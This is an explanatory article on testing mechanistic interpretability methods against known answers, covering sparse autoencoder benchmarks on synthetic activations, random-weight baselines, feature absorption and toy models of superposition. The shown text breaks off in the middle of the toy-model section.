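# Testing interpretability methods on tasks where the answer is already known

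## What a ground-truth task is and what kinds of truth it supplies

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network as well as its behaviour, and their methods produce claims such as "this direction marks words that begin with S" or "these two components copy a name from earlier in the text". Nobody can look up whether such a claim is right for a large language model, because engineers specify how the model trains but not which features or algorithms it learns.

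A ground-truth task is a task or model about which researchers know, independently of the interpretability method being tested, a fact that the method should find. They may have planted the fact themselves, for example by building artificial data from components they chose, or it may be public, like the rules of chess or the spelling of a word. They then run the method and check whether it finds the fact. How useful this check is depends on the kind of fact.

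### Activations, features and circuits

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. An activation is the vector of numbers the network produces at some layer for a given input. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every token position has a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Writing h_ℓ for the stream after layer ℓ:

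h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Attn is the attention block, which moves information between positions. MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately, and h′_ℓ is the stream just after the attention block adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the stream at any depth is the input vector plus everything that earlier components added to it, so researchers can ask what each component contributed.

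A feature is a property of the input that, on some account, the network represents. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions whose strengths add up:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α_mφ_m

Each φ is a direction and each α is the strength of that feature on the current input, usually zero. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all stand at right angles to one another, and the network has to let them overlap slightly. This is superposition. It would explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things. Neither idea is settled. Barez and colleagues cite a number of representations that do not fit straight directions and treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings. (A method that assumes directions will return directions either way.)

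Probes are one tool for finding features. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train with labels to read a property from activations, so they must already have the property in mind. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant, and turns the result into a prediction.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, small network that rebuilds activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of strengths z, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation ĥ:

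z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent, and its direction is the matching column of W_dec. In the standard version, training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths, which pushes the autoencoder to use few latents, and λ sets how much this term counts relative to the first. Researchers hope that the best way to rebuild the activations with few latents is to use the network's own features, but the loss doesn't measure whether the latents match those features.

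Probes and autoencoders describe what is present at one place in the network. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. Researchers test claims about a circuit by intervening on the network. In an interchange intervention, they run the model on a base input but replace some internal activation with the value it takes on a source input. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, write this as IntInv(M, base, source, V), the output of model M on the base input when the variable V holds its value from the source. Suppose the base prompt asks for the first letter of "dog" and the source prompt asks for the first letter of "short". If swapping one activation makes the model answer S, that activation carried information about the letter, or at least enough to change the answer.

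### Why good scores are not enough

Without an answer key, researchers fall back on indirect measures. For autoencoders the usual one is explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean of h‖²)

A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. Researchers also look at the text on which a latent fires most strongly and ask whether it makes sense.

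An explanation can score well on both measures and still be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 directions they chose, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, information nobody has for a real model. When some features were common and others rare, as seems to be the case in language models, four types of autoencoder all reached the same explained variance, 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, while the fourth recovered 43%.

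The same group then tested autoencoders on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with parts of the autoencoders deliberately fixed at or near random values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for properly trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of targeted editing, compared with 0.72. The Gemma result is somewhat weaker than it looks, because one of the restricted designs could still learn a good deal. It kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, but such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, and the space has 2,304 dimensions. The artificial data do not have this problem, because their true directions are known.

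Circuits raise the same difficulty. Gupta and colleagues observe that a procedure for checking circuits is valid only if it separates true circuits from false ones, and that nobody knows the true circuits of the models people care about. Interventions do not solve this problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on the hidden assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, notes that swapping an activation may change the output through a dormant or parallel pathway that the model was not relying on.

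### Three kinds of truth about the token "short"

"Known answer" can mean different things. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma-2-2B handles the first letters of words. One token from their study, "short", is enough to distinguish three of these meanings.

"The token begins with S" is a truth about the input. We can check it in a dictionary, and it doesn't depend on any neural network.

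The fact that "short" begins with S does not guarantee that a given model encodes it. A language model receives "short" as a single vector, not as five letters. In an untrained network that assigns every token a random vector, the vector for "short" is unrelated to those for other words beginning with S, such as "seven" and "sun". A probe trained on these vectors could memorise the words in its training set but would do no better than chance on new ones.

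A truth about the representation is that the model encodes the property in a certain direction. Chanin and colleagues trained linear probes for each letter on 80% of their tokens and tested them on the other 20%. The probes did well on the held-out tokens, so the vectors of S-words in Gemma share something. One of the autoencoder's latents, number 6510, looked like a detector for words that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1), but it did not activate on "short". Anyone relying on that latent would have wrongly concluded that the model had no record of this word's first letter, even though the probe could classify the token and the model could spell it.

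The missing information was in latent 1085, which fires on variants of the word "short". Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on this token, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. In this failure, called feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one contributes its direction instead.

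Whether the model uses the direction is a further question, a truth about the computation. The direction may well be present at the token "short" when the text is a film review and the next word has nothing to do with spelling. A probe would find it there all the same. To test for use, one has to take the information away. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) is the standard reference for this step: remove a property from the representation and measure what happens to the main task. With w for the probe's direction, the simplest removal is

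h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

which deletes the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest. If performance drops, the deleted part mattered. If it does not drop, the result is harder to read, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Chanin and colleagues ran a version of this on "short". Their prompt gave the model a couple of words with their first letters, then "short" with its first letter left blank. They scored the answer as the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. When they switched latents off one at a time, latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. They then removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, and switching it off again had almost no effect. So the model's answer for this token and prompt depended on the "starts with S" component of latent 1085, not on whatever else the latent encodes about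 "short". The experiment doesn't show how later layers use that component to produce the answer.

### Who fixes the truth

The different kinds of ground-truth task supply different truths, because a different party fixes the answer in each.

| Kind of test | Who or what fixes the truth | What researchers know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial activations | The researcher, who picks the directions and mixes them | The representation; there is no computation |
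| Small networks trained on chosen features | The researcher picks the features; training settles how the network stores them | The input |
| Compiled transformers | The programmer, whose program a compiler writes into the weights | The representation and the computation |
| Arithmetic | The rules of arithmetic | The input and the right answer |
| Board games | The rules of the game | The input: the state of the board |
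| Spelling | The letters of the token | The input |
| Models fine-tuned to follow a hidden rule | The researcher who chose the training data | The intended behaviour |

When only the input is known, a method's failure to find something is ambiguous. If a probe cannot find the position of a chess piece, the probe may be too weak, or the model may not represent that position at all. The model's behaviour can partly resolve the ambiguity. A model that reliably spells "short" must have information about the word's letters somewhere, though perhaps not as a direction or at the layer under study.

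Compiled transformers avoid the ambiguity but are less realistic. Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in transformers from Tracr, the best-known such compiler, are zero, and that none of their features are in superposition. As a compromise, their own benchmark uses ordinary-looking networks trained with a loss that makes chosen components behave like the steps of a known program and prevents the other components from affecting the answer.

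### Positive and negative controls

Ground-truth tasks can serve as positive or negative controls, like those used in laboratory experiments. A positive control contains a fact that a working method must find. A negative control contains nothing to find, so any reported finding is a false alarm. Either kind alone is easy to pass, because a method that always reports the feature passes every positive control, and one that never reports anything passes every negative control.

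The best-known positive control comes from outside machine learning. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as if it were a brain. Engineers understand this chip completely, down to each of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games as its "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

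Jonas and Kording first removed transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of lesions. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and a few of these transistors seemed to be needed only by Donkey Kong. But the chip's transistors implement simple operations such as addition, and one game happened to need a particular operation at a point where the others did not, so it would be wrong to call any of them a Donkey Kong transistor.

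Donkey Kong does fail to start without that transistor, so the lesion data were correct and the error was in the label. A causal experiment can correctly show that a part is necessary and still leave the researcher with a false description of what the part does. Jonas and Kording thought the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, which is a fair argument for the narrow tasks that interpretability researchers now favour.

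Their correlational methods did no better. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, much as neurons in the visual system respond to particular stimuli, but none of the five they show directly helped set that brightness. Another analysis correctly identified the chip's clock and read-write signal but did little to clarify how the chip processes information. The two authors concede that a processor is not a brain, and it is not a transformer either, but they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on something harder.

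The classic negative control in machine learning concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the classifier has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the new maps with the original. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

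The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed as they should when layers of the network were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however much of the network was random, and so did the related method Guided GradCAM. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a classifier at all. Some other methods fell in between. With integrated gradients, the bird in the picture was still visible after many layers had been randomized, although the signs of the map's values had already lost all correlation with the original. Someone judging the map only by eye would have missed that change.

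A later reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), reports that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the images. The study used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to pick out that object. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures. Guided Backpropagation did fail on the original images, but that does not show that the method is insensitive to the model on all images.

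Negative controls for language models have since found false positives in most families of methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparently significant brain activity. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with entirely random weights. A probe on the model's activations for 300 film reviews predicted better than chance whether a review was positive.

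The result probably arises because a random network still gives each word its own vector and passes it along, and words like "awful" recur across reviews. A probe can therefore read sentiment from the activations of a network that has learned nothing about sentiment. First letters are different because the probe is tested on tokens that were not in its training data, so what counts as an empty network depends on the question.

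Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared sparse autoencoders from trained and randomised Pythia language models. They had a language model describe each latent, then checked how well the description predicted where the latent fires. In the larger models, latents from randomised transformers scored about as well as latents from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers and on chess models had found differences between trained and random networks.

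Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the trained model but replaced every token's vector with fresh noise each time the token appeared, so that no word had a consistent vector. The scores fell to near chance. In the randomised transformers, by contrast, the latents did carry information about which word was present, since they tended to fire on one token or a handful. In the trained models, the latents fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, but the description scores did not reflect this difference.

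## Artificial activations built from known features

The surest way to know which features an activation contains is to build it from features you chose. Researchers pick a set of directions, add them in random combinations to make millions of vectors, and train a sparse autoencoder on those vectors. They then compare the autoencoder's latents with the original directions. Because the test doesn't use a language model, it shows only whether the autoencoder can recover the directions from their sums, not how a network computes.

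### Making the data

The recipe follows the linear representation hypothesis to the letter:

1. Choose the directions. Draw N random vectors d₁, …, d_N of length 1 in a space of D dimensions, with N much larger than D.
2. Choose which features fire. Feature i has a firing probability p_i. For each new sample, set z_i to 1 with that probability and to 0 otherwise.
3. Draw the strengths. Each feature that fires gets a random positive strength c_i, and all the others get 0.
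4. Add everything up.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the last two steps as

c_i = z_i · max(0, μ_i + σ_i ε_i)

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b

Here ε_i is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, μ_i and σ_i set feature i's typical strength and how much that strength varies, and b is a constant offset. The autoencoder receives only the activation a, and the researchers keep the directions, firings and strengths to check its results against.

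The problem is hard because feature directions overlap. Two random directions in D dimensions are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. Their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle) is typically about 1/√D in size. Measuring a feature's strength by projecting the activation onto its direction therefore adds error from the other active features. If k of them are active at strengths near 1, the error is typically about √(k/D).

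Researchers have used small versions of this recipe for years, some with fewer than ten features. SynthSAEBench is a large, standard version, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also made the features depend on one another, as concepts in text do.

They get correlation by replacing the separate coin flips of step 2. For each sample they draw 16,384 bell-curve numbers g_i that are correlated with one another, and feature i fires if g_i exceeds a threshold:

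z_i = 1 if g_i > Φ⁻¹(1 − p_i)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, so the threshold sets how often each feature fires. The correlations between the g_i determine which features tend to fire together. A full table of these correlations would have 16,384² entries, so they come from 25 shared random factors instead.

Of the features, 10,880 form a hierarchy of 128 trees. Each tree has one root and three levels below it, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can fire only when its parent fires, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Only one child of each parent can fire at a time, and its strength rises and falls with the parent's. The other 5,504 features are not in any tree.

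The directions are random, except that a short optimisation pushes them slightly apart. On average, a feature's direction has a similarity of about 0.15 to the one most like it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The number of features matters little because overlap grows only with the square root of its logarithm. The most common features fire on up to 40% of samples and the rarest on about one in 2,000. On average, 34 are active at once.

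### Scoring latents against the truth

With the answer key in hand, there are still several ways to mark the exam. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, scores the directions. One computes the cosine similarity between every latent's direction w_j and every true direction d_i, ignoring the sign, and pairs latents with features one to one so that the total is as high as possible. With L latents,

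MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) × sum over pairs of |w_j · d_i|

A perfect match scores 1. Random directions would score roughly 0.15 on SynthSAEBench because the nearest feature is usually about that close by chance.

The F1 score measures whether a latent fires at the right times. Each latent is treated as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which that feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the benchmark averages it over all latents. Two latents can have the same closest feature, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report the fraction of latents that track different features.

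Both scores are necessary because, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out, a latent's direction can match a feature exactly while the encoder never activates the latent when the feature is present. In one of the paper's test models, the best match pointed the opposite way to the true feature, with a weight of −0.82, and a steering test that assumed a positive match recorded an effect of exactly zero. MCC ignores signs, so it would still count such a latent as a fairly good match.

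Korznikov and colleagues instead start from the features. They take each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent and report how many features exceed 0.8. Having fewer latents than features limits this count, but not MCC or F1. The recommended dictionary for SynthSAEBench, for example, has 4,096 latents, so it could recover little more than a quarter of the features by this measure, however good each latent was.

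### Which latents to switch on

Autoencoder designs differ mainly in how they choose the few active latents.

| Variant | Latents active on an input |
|---|---|
| Standard (L1) | All those with a positive value; a penalty on the total strength keeps them few |
| TopK | The k strongest |
| BatchTopK | The strongest across a whole batch of inputs, k per input on average |
| JumpReLU | All those above a threshold that each latent learns for itself |
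| Matryoshka | Chosen here as in BatchTopK, but early latents must also work without the later ones |
| Matching Pursuit | Picked one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over |

A Matryoshka autoencoder has to rebuild the activation several times, with nested parts of its dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the first 128 latents, then the first 512, the first 2,048 and finally all 4,096, and add up the errors:

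loss = sum over m of ‖a − â_m‖²

where â_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The first 128 have to do as well as they can alone, which pushes common, general features into them.

Matching Pursuit has no separate encoder. It starts with the whole activation as the remainder r, finds the latent direction w with the largest projection onto it, subtracts that part, and repeats:

r_new = r − (w · r) w

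It stops after k rounds. This is more flexible than choosing latents in the usual single pass, because each choice depends on the earlier ones.

### What SynthSAEBench found

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained every design in the table except plain TopK, on 200 million samples each. They varied L0, the average number of latents active on an input, from 15 to 45. None of the autoencoders recovered the features cleanly. Matryoshka had the best F1 (peaking at about 0.88) and the best MCC, but its reconstructions were poor. Matching Pursuit had the highest explained variance but did badly on both feature scores, so choosing between these two by reconstruction would have meant picking the one that was worse at recovering features.

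Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes with the true labels, and the probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. A weighted sum of the activations is therefore enough to detect the features accurately, at least when labels are available. The comparison is a little unfair to the autoencoders, because each probe had a decision threshold tuned on labelled data, while a latent counted as firing whenever it was above zero. Some of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 may come from latents that are slightly above zero when they should be zero. The probes also covered the 4,096 most common features, whereas each latent's score depends on which feature it matches.

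Artificial data make it possible to investigate why Matching Pursuit explains so much of the variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 features but changed the number of dimensions from 768 to values between 256 and 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the other designs explained less of the variance, as expected for a harder problem, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even as its MCC and F1 fell.

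They think Matching Pursuit exploits the overlap. If its first few choices are slightly wrong, the remainder is a mixture of leftovers that corresponds to no feature. Matching Pursuit then searches the whole dictionary for the latent that best fits this remainder, and in a crowded space some latent will be fairly close. Adding that latent reduces the error but makes the list of active latents less accurate. An encoder that makes a single pass cannot compensate for its mistakes this way, which may be why the simple encoder has been so hard to beat, although in principle it is a crude way to find a sparse code.

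Correlation between features causes a milder form of the same problem. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, explained variance generally rose and F1 fell slightly. This fits earlier evidence that autoencoders merge features that often fire together.

Of course, all this would be of limited interest if autoencoders behaved differently on real activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five effects that appear both on their benchmark and in language models:

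- Matryoshka autoencoders do well on measures of latent quality despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well and do poorly on those measures.
- Latents are worse classifiers than supervised probes.
- A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

They conclude that results on the benchmark transfer to real models. The list is decent evidence that the data are not absurd, but all five effects were in the literature before the benchmark, so none was a prediction. The agreement also covers only which design does better, not how much better. The new finding is that Matching Pursuit exploits overlap, but whether it does so in a language model is unknown, because measuring that would require the true features.

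### A full-sized dictionary also fails

Scores were also imperfect in the artificial-data test by Korznikov and colleagues, which had one latent for every feature, so a small dictionary can't be the only cause of imperfect scores. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%. The features in that test fire independently, with no hierarchy.

In this version of the data, firing rates range from about once in 16 samples for the most common features to about once in 300,000 for the rarest. The autoencoders found the common features and missed nearly all the rest, which makes sense because a feature that rarely fires contributes very little to the average error.

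Rarity isn't the only factor, however. When Korznikov and colleagues gave every feature the same firing rate, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, and the other three recovered almost none. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, with an explained variance of about 0.67. It differs from TopK only in applying the limit of 20 active latents to the average over a batch instead of to each input. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit allows fewer solutions that reconstruct well with the wrong directions.

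One counterexample like this is enough to show that good reconstruction does not guarantee correct features. The experiment's implications for the three designs that failed are less clear.

These data are very crowded. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the leakage √(k/D) is about 0.45, compared with a strength of about 1 for a typical active feature. If an activation were projected onto all 3,200 true directions, roughly 40 absent features would look as strong as a typical present one. On SynthSAEBench the leakage is about 0.21, and such false readings would almost never occur. An ordinary encoder does little more than project and apply a threshold, so on the smaller data set it would misread many activations even if all its directions were correct. Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to be harder than their simplified setup, but I would not assume this.

 

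Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and scored them by the average best cosine similarity between true and learned directions. With 100 active latents, TopK scored 0.825, JumpReLU 0.499, BatchTopK 0.489 and Matryoshka 0.375. Matryoshka came last, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who created the benchmark, had found it best. The two groups used different scores and trained differently. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own artificial data, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for SynthSAEBench and gave Matryoshka a modified extra loss that revives latents that have stopped firing. Until someone runs both training recipes and compares them using the same score, the rankings may reflect the recipe as much as the design.

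There is also evidence that autoencoders can miss features that another method finds in the same data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the best sparse code of each activation and updating the directions. On a small artificial problem, the method started from a TopK autoencoder's directions, which had a recovery score of 0.87, and reached 0.94 within five rounds. When it started from random directions, which scored 0.30, it needed about 50 rounds to reach the same level.

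### Autoencoders with parts frozen at random

The other half of the paper by Korznikov and colleagues concerns real activations, where there is no answer key. They reasoned that if the usual scores detect learned features, then an autoencoder that is unable to learn part of its dictionary should do much worse. They built three such baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
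- The frozen encoder keeps random weights for deciding when latents fire, and learns only thresholds and directions.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They trained these and ordinary autoencoders on 500 million tokens, mostly using activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B and 73,728 latents. The results below are for BatchTopK with 160 active latents.

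| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the latent most associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment. Guessing gives 0.5. To test causal editing, researchers transfer some latent values from, for example, "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

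According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained autoencoders, but the two scores it cites come from different baselines. The frozen decoder comes close on probing (0.69 against 0.72) but does badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does well on editing (0.73 against 0.72) but badly on probing. Across all the paper's models and layers, trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing, and all 30 on explained variance.

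The editing scores also have a baseline of 0.5, because an edit that changes nothing fails completely on the target fact and succeeds completely on the others. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore close to the score for no edit. In a later layer of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored only 0.512 and the frozen versions scored between 0.491 and 0.509, so they were roughly tied, but none of them had much effect.

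The remaining baseline, the soft-frozen decoder, matches the trained version on editing and nearly matches it on automated descriptions of its latents. It can still learn a good deal, because its directions only need to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised this limit to 0.95, the editing score was still 0.681, even though a direction could have a similarity of at most about 0.31 with anything at right angles to its starting point. This makes the result harder to dismiss, though 0.31 is still far more than chance in 2,304 dimensions.

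The frozen decoder's directions are entirely random, yet its probing score comes within 0.03 of the trained autoencoder's. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A good single-latent classifier is therefore weak evidence that training found the feature.

Later papers tend to build on these baselines or add to the criticism of the scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls his audit complementary. On SynthSAEBench, he found that probes using 16 latents exceeded 99% accuracy for almost every trained autoencoder, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When nearly every autoencoder scores this high, probing accuracy cannot distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

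Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, included soft-frozen decoders in a comparison of six TopK autoencoders that all started from the same random weights. He switched off one latent at a time and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. Researchers usually do this at the token where the latent activates most strongly, but that token depends on the autoencoder. For any two of the six, it was the same token for only 13.9% of latents. At these tokens, the autoencoders seemed to differ in which latents mattered. When Noël measured all six at the same tokens, the difference in Gemma-2-2B was too small to distinguish from zero.

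Soft-freezing the decoder made no detectable difference to which of the 93 latents in that comparison were important. One explanation is that a soft-frozen autoencoder learns much the same thing as an ordinary one, which would make it a poor random baseline. Another, which Korznikov and colleagues favour, is that ordinary training barely moves the directions from their starting points. Noël trained on only 12 million tokens, so his directions had less time to move than those of Korznikov and colleagues. His result fits either explanation.

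Korznikov and colleagues have since narrowed their conclusion, and the evidence supports the narrower claim much better. In the abstract of an earlier version, they wrote that autoencoders recover only 9% of true features and do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the revised paper, they include TopK's better result in the main findings, aim their criticism at the evaluation metrics, and add that this is "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

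### Does failure here condemn a method?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. They argue that a design that fails on data built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis has little hope of working on a real language model. This is true only if the artificial data are easier than real activations in every respect that matters.

The scores don't penalize a dictionary for having only 4,096 latents when there are 16,384 features to represent. Chanin built an ideal dictionary from the first 4,096 true directions, with the true strengths as its activations, and by construction it scores 1.0 on both MCC and F1.

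But training would not lead there. Suppose an autoencoder has only one latent for two features at right angles, "dog" and "golden retriever", both with strength 1, and half of the dogs are golden retrievers. If the latent points exactly at "dog", it reconstructs the dogs that aren't golden retrievers perfectly but misses the retriever part of the rest, for an average squared error of 0.5. Tilting it about 32 degrees towards "golden retriever" reduces the average error to 0.19, the lowest possible with one latent. Its cosine similarity with "dog" is then only 0.85, so an autoencoder that minimised its loss perfectly would still get the feature wrong.

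Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that narrow dictionaries encourage such mixing. Their answer is that autoencoders for language models are always narrower than the number of true features, so the mixing is the very problem that new designs should solve. That is a good reason to keep the benchmark as it is. It also means that a low score may be the fault of the training objective, and a design that fails with one objective might succeed with another. (A full-sized dictionary is no cure either. Latents can still absorb one another's features when the features form a hierarchy, a failure that reappears in the spelling tests.)

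The settings are a more serious worry, because nobody knows the right ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the number of features in a language model, their correlations, their hierarchy and their overlap are all unknown, and that there may be phenomena nobody has thought to include. They respond that they varied many of the settings and the overall pattern held, with Matryoshka best on features and Matching Pursuit best on reconstruction. The pattern did mostly hold, but when they made the strengths of each feature vary widely, the standard L1 design had the best MCC of all, and they do not know why. In the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, a change in firing rates alone moved TopK from 43% to 99.9%, so a design's failure under one set of guesses about the data is weak grounds for giving up on it.

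Korznikov and colleagues instead consider TopK's advantage an artefact of the artificial data, because frozen versions of TopK also did nearly as well as the trained version on real activations. They may be right, but their evidence does not show it. By their own argument, the scores they used on real activations cannot detect whether an autoencoder has found the true features.

When a method fails a test, the scoring procedure is sometimes more likely to be at fault than the method. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026), a method for finding causally important latents recovered none of 50 planted directions in 64 dimensions in any of 24 runs, even when a cosine similarity of 0.3 counted as a match. About one in 130 pairs of random directions in 64 dimensions is that similar. A few hundred random latents should therefore have matched many of the 50 by chance, so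 the zero score suggests that the procedure selected very few latents or compared them incorrectly.

By contrast, the assumption of linearity favours sparse autoencoders, which look for directions, so their failures are stronger evidence and their successes weaker evidence. Defenders of autoencoders often suggest that they struggle on language models because real features are not linear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that the designs struggle even when every feature is linear, so the main bottleneck lies in the autoencoders and their training. Their results show that poor performance can occur without non-linear features, but cannot rule out that such features also contribute to it in real models.

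The geometry is perhaps the least realistic choice. In SynthSAEBench, a child feature never fires without its parent, but their directions are no more related than those of any other two features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they model no geometry beyond random overlap. The directions a network learns may not be random, because training can arrange them according to which features occur together.

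## Small networks trained on known features

In SynthSAEBench, researchers choose both the features and their directions. A more realistic test is to choose only the features and let training determine the directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) did this in *Toy Models of Superposition* to find out whether a network would ever store more features than it has dimensions. They used networks small enough to draw on paper.

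### Five features in two dimensions

The input x is a list of n numbers, each of which is one feature. With probability S, called the sparsity, a feature is 0. Otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuilds it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone, and b is a constant offset for each feature. Training minimises

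loss = average of Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance that the researchers gave to feature i. Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Researchers therefore know the features before training and can read the directions from the weights afterwards, with no interpretability method in between.

Elhage and colleagues gave five features of differing importance to a network with two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

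A little arithmetic explains the change. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If each has length 1, a feature's dot product is 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, and ignore the offset. Before the ReLU the outputs are

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

and the ReLU removes both negative errors. A small negative offset can trim the two 0.31s as well. Now suppose features 1 and 3 are both active. After the ReLU the outputs are

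(0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0)

so the strongest output belongs to feature 2, which is absent. The pentagon works only if features rarely fire together. At 80% sparsity, two or more of the five are active on 26% of inputs; at 90%, on only 8%.

For inputs with a single active feature at strength 1, Elhage and colleagues split the loss into two competing terms:

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

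The first term of the loss falls when the network stores a feature. The second measures interference between features, and the ReLU keeps negative interference from adding to it. Without the ReLU, interference in either direction raises the loss, and storing more features than there are dimensions never reduces the loss further.

They also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

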